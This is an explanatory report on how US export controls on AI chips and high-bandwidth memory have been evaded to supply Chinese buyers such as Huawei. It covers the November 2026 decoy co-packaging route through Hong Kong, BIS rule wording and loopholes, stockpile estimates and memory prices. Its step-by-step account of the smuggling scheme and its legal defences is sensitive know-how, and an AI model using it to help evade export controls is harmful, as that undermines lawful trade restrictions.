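# How controlled AI memory and chips were diverted to China before the November 2026 memory-smuggling reports

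## What was reported in November 2026, and what does a reader need to know first?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI processors to China since October 2022 and sales of the fast memory those processors depend on since December 2024. Both have reached Chinese buyers anyway. Traders have ordered chips through front customers, shipped servers through third countries under false descriptions, and put memory into products that the rules allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, has rewritten them several times, in part to close these routes.

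### The route through Hong Kong

On 2 November 2026, the US technology news site The Information published *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, which describes one smuggling route. The smugglers move high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made by two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix. Neither company may sell standalone HBM to China without US permission, so the smugglers send it there attached to something else.

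The scheme begins with a chip design firm owned by a man in his forties with a background in the Korean chip industry. The firm's server processors are so weak that no data centre would buy them, but TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* explained the next day that having a processor to build gives the firm a reason to order top-grade HBM in volume. The memory goes to Taiwan, South Korea or Southeast Asia, where a packaging house (a company that assembles other firms' components into finished chips) joins it with the processor in a single package. This step is known as co-packaging. The cheap processor is a decoy that makes the whole package count as a processor instead of memory.

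The package then travels to Hong Kong under a processor's export code. Couriers and daily commuters carry it into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops in Shenzhen heat it until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processor away. Many units crack or warp in the process because the memory can't withstand fast heating or long exposure.

The smugglers accept those losses because of the price. According to Stan (2026), in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*, a Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, now sells in China for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. An AI processor usually needs six to eight units. 서 (2026), in *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business, calculates that the memory alone costs $24,000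 to $32,000 per processor.

Most of the buyers are reportedly customers of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend line of AI processors. According to The Information's sources, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its computing power output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it also had ten times the usable domestic supply in smuggled memory in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11%.

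The November report's account of the smuggling method is better supported than its account of the scale. It describes the method in detail, and analysts had described a similar route through Taiwan in April 2025. The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people familiar with the company's supply chain, nearly all of them unnamed. TechRadar noted that the account includes no shipment volumes, seizures or company names, and The Information itself called the full extent of the trade unclear. The $4,000 figure comes from one broker, who has goods to sell. The practice may be spreading. One smuggler said that several competitors now used his route, that this made discovery more likely, and that he planned to sell most of his stake in his company in 2027.

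Samsung and SK hynix both told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Nothing in the report contradicts them, because the scheme works without the memory maker's knowledge. According to 서, The Information nonetheless said the two companies could face US scrutiny if their memory is found in Chinese processors, even if they did not export it to China themselves.

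All of this comes from press reports that cite anonymous sources. An indictment is stronger evidence because prosecutors have to name defendants and describe particular shipments, though they have not yet proved their claims. A guilty plea or conviction is stronger still. Analysts' estimates of quantity depend on their assumptions. The earlier cases include all of these kinds of evidence, so some claims about them deserve more confidence than others.

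### What high-bandwidth memory is

An accelerator is a processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Buyers usually compare accelerators by calculations per second, but the processors often sit idle while they wait for data. A language model repeatedly reads its stored parameters from memory as it produces text, so if the memory delivers them slowly, extra calculating power goes unused. Computer scientists have called this problem the "memory wall" since 1994.

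High-bandwidth memory (HBM) moves data to and from the processor faster than ordinary computer memory and uses less power to do it. Ordinary memory sits on its own chips elsewhere on the circuit board and reaches the processor through fairly narrow channels. To make HBM, a manufacturer piles up several memory dies (a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry before packaging) and connects them with tiny vertical wires. Another die at the bottom handles communication with the processor. The finished pile is called a stack, and the industry counts and prices HBM by the stack. The stack sits right beside the processor in the same package, which allows many more parallel connections between them.

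SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in December 2013, working with the US processor company AMD. The first product to contain HBM was an AMD graphics chip for video games in 2015, and Nvidia followed in 2016 with a data-centre processor. The later generations are HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E, each faster than the last. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on gaps in the US controls, puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip. Every major maker of accelerators now uses HBM, and a maker limited to an older generation sells a worse product however good its processor is.

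The Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production. The two Korean firms hold more than 80% of the market. In early 2026, China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was still producing second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first made in 2016.

HBM is made as a separate part, which is the most important fact about it for smuggling. The memory maker finishes the stack in its own factory. A different company, usually a contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan, makes the processor die, and a packaging house puts the two together. Before packaging, the stack is a small, valuable, finished component that one company sells and ships to another. This allowed the United States to control HBM as an item in its own right, but it also means that a buyer who gets hold of loose stacks can use them with its own processor.

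### How US rules reach goods made abroad

A US rule plainly covers an accelerator shipped from California to Shanghai, but it is less obvious why the rule should cover memory that a Korean company makes in Korea.

Under its foreign direct product rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over certain goods made outside the United States if the maker used American technology, software or tools. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which introduced the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), explains that each rule covers only a specific combination of goods, destinations, users or uses. The rules cover many advanced chips because many of the foreign factories that make them rely on American software and equipment.

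A foreign contract manufacturer or packaging house that produces a processor die on a modern production process (16 or 14 nanometres or finer) has to presume that the die is a controlled AI chip unless someone establishes otherwise. A packaging house on a US-approved list could do so by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. 이 (2026) counted 24 approved packaging companies worldwide, six of them Korean, in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in South Korea's Electronic Times. Small design firms without their own US approval were the main users of this exception.

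Once goods fall under US authority, the exporter may need a licence, which is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses them. Re-exports, which are shipments of such goods from one foreign country to another, can also need a licence, as can transfers between parties within a single country.

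BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies, organisations and people that the US government regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a special licence to deal with anyone on it, and these licences are hard to get. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In December 2024, alongside the HBM control, BIS announced that it was adding 140 companies. The restrictions are harder to apply to a subsidiary under another name. BIS wrote a rule to extend them to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms, but suspended it for one year in November 2025 as part of trade talks with China, AI Frontiers reported.

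US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since the end of 2020, so sending a shipment there first does not legally avoid the controls on China. The US legal question therefore depends more on the export code for the shipment to Hong Kong than on the commuters who carry memory in their luggage. If the package really qualifies as a weak processor, the shipment may not need a licence. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* asked whether it is still smuggling if it is technically legal. The answer depends on how BIS's rule treats memory attached to a processor, and the wording favours the smugglers less than they seem to believe.

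Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one declared or permitted. Transshipment means routing goods through a third country to hide their final destination. Component recovery means removing memory or processors from a finished product to use in another. A single shipment can involve all three.

### What was controlled, and from when

Whether a given shipment broke US rules depends on its date as well as its contents. The main changes are these.

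- October 2022: accelerators. BIS created an entry in its control list, 3A090, for the most powerful AI chips, with a companion entry for computers that contain them, and required a licence to send either to China.
- October 2023: wider limits. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) the agency adjusted the performance thresholds and extended the licence requirement to further groups of countries. From 17 November 2023 it also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Later rule changes made that last point ambiguous, and BIS reaffirmed it on 31 May 2026, according to the legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
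- December 2024: HBM. The control took effect on 2 December, but BIS did not require exporters to comply with it until 31 December.
- April 2025: Nvidia's H20. The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell this accelerator, which the company had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the 2023 limits. That summer the government reversed course and said it would grant licences.
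- January 2026: Nvidia's H200. BIS moved this more powerful accelerator, and others of similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: remote use and packaging. BIS began to require licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese customers with more than a set amount of computing power, as described in 이데일리's *美 AI 대중봉쇄 강화...韓 AIDC, 中고객 못 받는다* (2026). The same rule withdrew the transistor-count exception from design firms based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The stated worry was that Chinese companies were using paper firms in third countries to get chips made.

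The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of H200 sales to China in January 2026, but an exporter still needs a licence for every sale. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. The presumption of denial remains for an H200 sent to China from a third country.

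Similar shipments could be legal or illegal depending on their dates. A Korean company that shipped HBM to a Chinese customer on 20 December 2024 did not breach the new memory control, although BIS had already announced it. The same shipment in mid-January 2025 would have needed a licence. Selling an H20 to a Chinese internet company did not require a licence in 2024 but did in May 2025. An H100 delivered in 2024 to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence even if it never left Malaysia. Sending an H200 from Singapore to Shenzhen without a licence was still illegal in March 2026, as it had been a year earlier, regardless of what Washington had by then decided about direct sales.

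## Why did the memory ban not cover memory attached to a processor?

The December 2024 rule controls high-bandwidth memory only while the memory is a separate part. Once a packaging company has joined the memory to a processor, BIS normally ignores the memory and classifies the package by the processor's computing speed, so a package with a slow enough processor needs no licence as an AI chip.

BIS deliberately exempted memory packaged with a processor, and it had a reasonable case for doing so. The exemption applies only when the package's "dominant function" is processing, which gives BIS a possible way to act against abuse. BIS did not define that phrase when it published the rule, and whether exporting a decoy package is legal depends largely on what it means.

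### What the control covers

Paragraph c of entry 3A090 covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose density over plain bandwidth because a chip designer could otherwise get round the limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Any dynamic memory chip above the threshold counts as HBM, whatever it is called and even if it departs from the industry's published standards.

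The standard speeds of each generation show how much the threshold covers. A stack of any generation from HBM2 to HBM3E exchanges data over 1,024 lines, so its bandwidth is 1,024 times the speed of one line, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Stack area varies between makers and models, so the table assumes a round 110 square millimetres for every generation as an illustration. It also gives the area at which each generation would drop to the threshold.

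| Generation | Speed per line (gigabits/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Density at 110 mm² (GB/s per mm²) | Area at which density falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2.0 | 256 | 2.3 | 128 mm² |
| HBM2E | 3.2 | 410 | 3.7 | 205 mm² |
| HBM3 | 6.4 | 819 | 7.4 | 410 mm² |
| HBM3E | 9.2 | 1,178 | 10.7 | 589 mm² |

Only the slowest HBM2 comes close to the threshold. An HBM2E stack would have to be almost twice the assumed size to fall below it, and an HBM3E stack more than five times. BIS also stated in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, though it did not show its calculations.

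HBM2E is therefore well within the ban, along with more advanced memory. The decoy route that analysts described in April 2025 carried HBM2E, and nobody would have bothered to attach it to a processor if it could have been legally exported to China on its own.

BIS then qualified the control in a technical note, under which paragraph c does not cover chips that combine HBM and logic (circuits that calculate or control rather than store data) "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". The control still covers HBM that its maker has permanently fixed to a logic die, if that die is designed as a control interface and contains the circuitry for sending and receiving signals.

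BIS needed that second sentence because an ordinary HBM stack already sits on a die that handles its communication with the processor. Without the sentence, a seller could have called that die "logic" and claimed the exclusion for any HBM stack.

### Why BIS judged the package by its processor

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted HBM to slow China's effort to make its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. A loose HBM stack can go into any of those chips, but BIS assumed that a stack inside a finished product was no longer available for that purpose. It therefore described its concern as HBM exported "as a stand-alone commodity" and called the existing controls on finished products sufficient for the rest. It also pointed to a general practice in US export law, under which an exporter usually classifies a machine as a whole rather than part by part.

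A wider ban would also have cost companies sales. BIS noted that some HBM might end up in consumer electronics that raised no concerns about advanced AI. Nvidia's H20 also contained HBM, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until April 2025. If paragraph c had covered packaged memory, it would have stopped those sales months before the government decided to restrict them.

So the package is assessed under paragraphs a and b, which cover processing performance. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). For a processor that handles 8-bit numbers, the exporter multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by eight. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which has a TPP of 4,800. If a chip supports several number formats, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP.

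The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's modern logic dies, in square millimetres. The two measures combine as follows:

- Paragraph a covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its performance density is at least 5.92.
- Paragraph b covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and also a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

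All of these tests require a TPP of at least 1,600. A decoy processor that performs 10 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of 100 square millimetres would have a TPP of 80, one-twentieth of that minimum, and a performance density of 0.8, so it would fall outside both paragraphs. Adding HBM3E stacks would change neither figure, because neither formula includes memory and the area counts only logic dies. With eight stacks, the package would still fall outside both paragraphs while holding $32,000 of memory at the price The Information's broker quoted.

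A decoy could be more powerful than this, since a processor can perform almost 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second and stay below 1,600. Paragraphs a and b also do not apply to chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

BIS's reasoning holds as long as the memory stays attached to the processor. If a workshop can remove the memory, a test of the processor does not show what the buyer is getting.

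### The checks that BIS did write

Some American and allied companies have their chips packaged in China, and a strict licence requirement would have delayed that work. BIS therefore created an exception that lets them send certain HBM to China without applying for a licence each time. The conditions in BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* are strict, and most of them are meant to prevent loose stacks from being diverted.

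The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or one of a list of partner countries, and may not have a Chinese parent. The memory's bandwidth density must be below 3.3, which on the table's assumptions allows the slower HBM2 but nothing newer, though HBM2E exceeds the limit by a fairly small margin. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, and they must go straight to the packaging site. Distributors may not receive them, because BIS saw a greater risk of diversion in sales through middlemen. The only intermediaries allowed are freight forwarders and customs agents hired by the packaging site. The packaging may not take place at a Chinese facility that makes advanced chips, and the finished product must normally stay under the limits in 3A090.

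The packaging house or the exporter must also account for the stacks. A packaging house with American or allied owners must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the named designer. Any other packaging house must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number sent out. A gap of more than 1% is a "red flag", BIS's term for a warning sign that an exporter has to investigate. The exporter may not ship to that designer or packaging site again until it has explained the gap. If it can't, it must report the dates, quantities and names involved to BIS within 60 days of discovering the gap. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

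These rules guard against a packaging house or middleman who keeps some of the memory. They would have done much less against the scheme reported in November 2026, even if they had applied to it. In that scheme the designer is the smuggler, so requiring the designer to buy the stacks is no obstacle. The packaging house can be honest and ship every stack it receives in a finished product, so the count matches, and the product is far below the processing limits. The memory is removed later, in Shenzhen, after the last check. Only the density cap would have hindered the scheme, since HBM3E is several times too fast to qualify.

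In any case, the exception's checks applied only to shipments that would otherwise need a licence. BIS required a licence for HBM only on shipments to or within Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China but not Taiwan or South Korea. A memory maker could therefore send stacks to a customer in Taiwan with no licence, no count and no bar on distributors. The requirement was narrower than the one for AI processors, which at the time covered additional countries. BIS confirmed in the rule that HBM could go to those additional countries without a licence if no other restriction applied.

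An exporter also needs a licence to send HBM anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that the memory is for a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. This rule covers a Chinese firm's branch in Taiwan, but not a design firm with Korean or Taiwanese owners, at least while the supplier has no reason to suspect where the memory will go.

The decoy route therefore avoids the ban in two steps. The memory first goes as HBM to the packaging house, a destination for which it needs no licence. It then goes to Hong Kong, for which HBM does need a licence, but the exporter now declares the goods as a processor.

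### Is a decoy package a processor in law?

An exporter defending the second journey would probably start with the word "function". A device's function is what it does when switched on, and a decoy package processes data, however slowly. The memory has no separate function because it holds what the processor is working on, as it does in any AI chip. The technical note contains no test of price, processor quality or the buyer's plans. The only logic die it singles out for control is a control interface, and a server processor is not one.

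BIS's explanation supports this argument because it stressed stand-alone memory. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, similarly wrote in April 2025, in a passage quoted by TechRadar, "The HBM export ban is specifically for raw HBM packages." The exclusion was publicly known, since lawyers at the US firm Sheppard Mullin pointed it out in their commentary on the rule.

An exporter could also make a more technical defence based on the density formula. Under the note, the density of a stack inside a package is calculated from the bandwidth and area of the package. Processor packages are much larger than memory stacks. A package 25 millimetres on each side has an area of 625 square millimetres, so with a single HBM3E stack inside, its density is about 1.9, which is below the threshold. On this reading, the package would escape paragraph c even if its dominant function were memory. The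 problem with this reading is that anyone could then exempt a stack by mounting it on a bigger base. BIS would presumably answer that it meant the memory's own package.

The argument that the ban does cover these packages rests on the word "dominant". If any working processor were enough to exclude a package, BIS could have left the word out. The word calls for some comparison between what the processor and the memory contribute. In the reported scheme, that comparison heavily favors the memory, since the workshop keeps it and throws the processor away. TechRadar found it hard to argue that processing is the dominant function when nearly all the value lies in the memory. The rule's purpose also supports this reading, since BIS imposed the control to keep foreign HBM out of Chinese AI chips, which is where these stacks are going.

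The second reading is stronger on the facts that The Information reported. The designer seems to have made a processor that nobody would want, and evidence of that would be very damaging in court. This argument would be weaker against a more careful smuggler, because a processor with a TPP of 1,500 could do real work in a server and still pass the tests in paragraphs a and b. The exporter could then plausibly say that the package was for processing, even if a workshop later stripped it. A criminal case would also be harder because American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal provision in the defendant's favour.

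Winning the argument about "dominant function" would not make the whole scheme lawful. The exclusion applies only to paragraph c. Once the workshop in Shenzhen removes the stack, it is stand-alone HBM again, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export it to China or transfer it within the country. BIS would normally refuse that licence to a buyer headquartered in China. When it explained a temporary licence issued with the same rule, BIS said that any later transfer of HBM must meet the requirements in force at the time, whether or not the HBM had been built into another product in the meantime. Restrictions on particular customers, such as those on Huawei under the Entity List, also apply separately from the classification of the goods.

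US rules also prohibit a company from going ahead with a shipment when it knows a violation is about to follow. An exporter who sends decoys to Hong Kong knowing that a workshop will remove and sell the memory could therefore be liable even if the package itself counts as a processor. Proving a violation is hard, because a memory maker or packaging house may know nothing about the last step, and the people who carry it out are in China, beyond the practical reach of American investigators.

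### Has BIS closed the gap since?

Chinese buyers stocked up on memory in the weeks before exporters had to comply with the December 2024 rule. BIS has rewritten its chip controls several times since then, but the exclusion for co-packaged memory still appears to be in place.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took account of packaged memory in its January 2025 rule on chip foundries. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the higher transistor limits due in 2027 and 2029 are only for packages without HBM. But the rule applies to the processor die, and a very weak processor can stay under the ordinary limit. The January 2026 revision, which eased BIS's review of H200 sales, amended the licensing parts of the regulations but not the part containing the control list, where the "dominant function" wording appears.

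The November 2026 rule came out two weeks after The Information's report and amends the control list. The opening summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the limits on overseas data centres and foreign design firms, a licence requirement for AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and the formal repeal of an unenforced rule from January 2025. None of these changes concerns memory attached to a weak processor. The new data-centre control expressly excludes HBM, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

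The limits on design firms could still make decoys harder to produce in some places. 이 reports that the only option left for a firm based in one of those five countries is to obtain US approval as a designer. The same now applies to a firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country of concern, wherever the firm itself is based. A Korean or Taiwanese design firm with no such parent keeps the old options, and a smuggler with contacts in the Korean chip industry would find it easiest to set up a firm in Korea or Taiwan.

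BIS does not seem to have explained what "dominant function" means either. In November 2026, TechRadar still quoted the original wording as the test in force, and noted that AI Frontiers had urged BIS that February to issue red flags for exporters. BIS is accepting public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

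## How much foreign memory did China stockpile, and why did it run short?

According to published estimates, Chinese companies bought most of the foreign memory in Chinese accelerators before the ban took effect, so they did not need decoy processors to obtain it. Those purchases were not smuggling unless they broke another rule, most likely the one restricting sales to Huawei. Smuggling became profitable when this stock ran down and Chinese factories could not replace it.

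### Thirteen million stacks

The usual figure for the stockpile comes from SemiAnalysis. In April 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put it at 13 million stacks and named Samsung as China's largest supplier. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Samsung had sent 11.4 million of these directly to China. Seven million of Samsung's stacks went between 2 December 2024, when BIS announced the control, and 31 December, when exporters had to start complying. Other suppliers and shipping methods account for the remaining 1.6 million.

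Seven million stacks in 29 days is about 240,000 a day. SemiAnalysis attributes the rush partly to Samsung's failure to get its memory into Western accelerators, which left Samsung looking for other buyers. The US government had also been signaling the ban for nine months before the rule came out, according to AI Frontiers. It values the December purchases at more than $1 billion, or roughly $140 a stack.

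Samsung's accounts are little help in checking this. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the company's memory revenue nearly doubled in 2024, to 84.46 trillion won. A billion dollars was then about 1.4 trillion won, less than 2% of that total, so the annual figure would look much the same whether the December sales were real or heavily overstated.

SemiAnalysis says that 13 million stacks would supply 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which is consistent with eight stacks per chip (13 million / 8 = 1.625 million). This is an upper limit because it assumes that every stack ends up in a working 910C. A separate AI Frontiers forecast assumes that only 70% of packaged chips work, and at that rate the same stock would yield about 1.14 million.

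The firm's own production figures allow a rougher check. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. A 910C contains two 910B dies. If a 910B therefore uses half as many stacks as a 910C, or four, and all the other processors were 910Bs, two years of shipments would contain about 7.9 million stacks. If three in ten packages failed and their memory was lost, Huawei would have used about 11.2 million. The rest of the stockpile could have gone to other Chinese chip designers or stayed in a warehouse. The stockpile estimate is therefore compatible with the production estimate, but both come from the same firm.

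AI Frontiers reaches the same total by a different route:

| Source of the stacks | Patel and colleagues | AI Frontiers |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, before 2 December 2024 | 4.4 million | 6 million |
| Samsung, 2 to 31 December 2024 | 7 million | 7 million |
| Other suppliers and methods | 1.6 million | none listed |
| Total | 13 million | 13 million |

The 4.4 million is what remains of Samsung's 11.4 million after the December shipments. The two accounts differ by 1.6 million stacks, exactly the amount that SemiAnalysis assigns to other suppliers and methods. AI Frontiers may have subtracted seven million from 13 million and credited the whole remainder to Samsung. Its article says that Huawei uses some stockpiled SK hynix memory, which doesn't fit a stockpile made up only of Samsung's. SemiAnalysis's breakdown is more believable, but the matching totals probably come from the same estimate.

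SemiAnalysis is not quite consistent about dates either. In April it wrote that Huawei had built up all 13 million stacks before any ban. Its September total includes unspecified "methods of shipment", which may include the memory it says arrived on decoy processors in early 2025. Even if the decoy processors carried all 1.6 million stacks that Samsung did not ship directly, Samsung's direct shipments would still make up 88% of the total.

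### When a purchase before the ban could still be illegal

Before the December rule, exporting HBM did not in itself require a licence, but Huawei was already on the Entity List. In 2020 the United States had extended the restrictions on Huawei to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A Korean company that sold HBM to Huawei in 2024 without a licence would probably have broken that rule. Selling the same memory to an unlisted Chinese company would not have broken it, unless the seller knew that Huawei was going to receive the memory.

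The accounts differ on who the buyers were. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory on to Huawei. AI Frontiers names Huawei and Baidu, a Chinese internet company, as the companies that stockpiled Samsung memory before December, but does not say who placed the orders. The Korea Times reports only that observers assumed Huawei was a key contributor to Samsung's sales in China.

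None of this shows that Samsung dealt with Huawei or knew where its memory was going. But the restrictions can also apply to transfers within China, so if the customers in between bought memory to pass on to Huawei, they may have broken the rules even if Samsung did not. SemiAnalysis does not name the customers.

### Samsung and SK hynix memory inside the Ascend 910C

The best physical evidence comes from TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart to identify their components. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of an Ascend 910C. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found HBM2E from Samsung and SK hynix in two different samples of the 910C. TechInsights also concluded that the processor dies came from TSMC, part of a separate stockpile.

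SK hynix and Samsung gave Bloomberg much the same denials that they gave The Information a year later. Samsung added that it had no business relationships with the entities named in the US rules. Huawei did not respond to a request for comment made during a week-long Chinese holiday.

Neither denial conflicts with the teardown. Two years earlier, according to Daum's *Samsung Electronics denies business ties with Huawei* (2023), a teardown of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone had also found storage chips from SK hynix, and Samsung gave much the same answer then as in 2025.

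The teardowns confirm that Huawei had Korean HBM and that some of it came from SK hynix. They are much weaker evidence of smuggling, because a stack looks the same whether it reached Huawei through a legal sale in 2023, the December rush or a decoy package in 2025. A manufacturing date would settle the question only if it fell after the ban. An earlier date would not show how long the stack had been stored or how many traders had owned it. The generation does not help either, since HBM2E was an old product by then and the decoy route that analysts described in April 2025 also carried it. Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the memory.

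Two samples are also too few to determine how much of Huawei's memory came from each company. The stockpile is the most likely source, given its estimated size, but that conclusion is based on SemiAnalysis's numbers, not on what TechInsights found inside the chips.

### The forecast of a shortage

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. They thought memory had replaced processor dies as the main constraint. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could soon make enough dies for several million accelerators a year, but most would be useless without memory. They expected Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 Ascends in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026, assuming no smuggling. They thought output could have passed five million with unlimited memory.

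SemiAnalysis also pointed out that Chinese officials in trade talks had asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM, but not to restore access to TSMC or to advanced chipmaking machines. This supports the forecast, since governments tend to ask for what they lack. However, SemiAnalysis was arguing for tighter controls in the same article, and a severe shortage strengthened its argument that the controls worked.

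The forecast depended on how quickly CXMT could take over. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about two million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so two million would supply only 250,000, and 300,000 would need 2.4 million.

Five months later, AI Frontiers estimated that CXMT and other Chinese manufacturers could produce about seven million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 accelerators. The calculation works only if "dies" means stacks. At eight stacks per accelerator, and with 30% lost to failed packages, seven million stacks would be enough for about 610,000 accelerators. If each stack took eight memory dies, seven million dies would be enough for fewer than 80,000. Read as stacks, the estimate is three and a half times SemiAnalysis's, though AI Frontiers called its numbers highly uncertain.

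### What CXMT had managed by late 2026

Both estimates now look too high. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* (2026) reported in August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (2026) described this as risk production, which starts before a manufacturer has fully proved the process, and said mass production could follow in 2027.

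By late October CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed people and relayed in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E was usable, against around 70% at SK hynix, so CXMT must start between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many units to produce the same number it can sell. One of the sources said the memory performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 in tests, and one said it would probably cost more than comparable foreign products.

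A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Seven million stacks would surely count as volume, and two million probably would too. SemiAnalysis did correctly predict that CXMT would likely be able to make HBM3E in 2026.

Huawei launched its Ascend 950PR in March 2026 with memory that TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) called in-house. Downing noted that Huawei has not said who manufactures it. CXMT is one candidate, and AI Frontiers suggested that Huawei might make the memory itself with partners. "In-house" may also describe only the design. The label therefore does not show that Huawei has stopped needing foreign memory, and The Information's sources said in November that its next flagship will mostly use Samsung and SK hynix stacks.

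### Prices in 2026

By September 2026, Chinese chipmakers had sharply raised the prices of finished accelerators as the shortage drove up memory costs, three people told Reuters for *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for its forthcoming Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% above its price two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, had raised the price of its next processor by 20% to 30%.

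Prices of older models rose too. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), citing the Reuters report in *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, wrote that the price of a 910C card had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Cambricon responded that it had published no news of a price increase and told investors to rely on its official announcements.

The 910C was still on sale nine months after SemiAnalysis expected foreign memory to run out, which suggests that the stock lasted longer than forecast or that Huawei found more. At the card's price of 110,000 yuan, or about $16,400, Huawei could cover at most $2,050 for each of its eight memory stacks, even if everything else in the card were free. Huawei is therefore very unlikely to be filling 910Cs with memory bought at the $4,000 that a Shenzhen broker quoted to The Information in November. That quote was for HBM3E, while the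 samples that TechInsights opened contained HBM2E.

It fits the 950DT better. Huawei gives that card a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, which would take at least four HBM3E stacks at standard speeds. Four stacks at the broker's price would cost $16,000, a little over 40% of Huawei's asking price for the card. That is a large share, but memory accounts for much of an AI chip's cost even without a smuggler's markup.

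Reuters' sources also said that HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times more than usual, as Popa reported. This makes a large markup credible but does not confirm the $4,000. Memory is scarce everywhere, so the ban is not the only cause. The head of Micron said in June 2026 that supply would stay tight beyond 2027. Demand inside China was also growing. Reuters reported that the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from 50,000 AI chips to 100,000.

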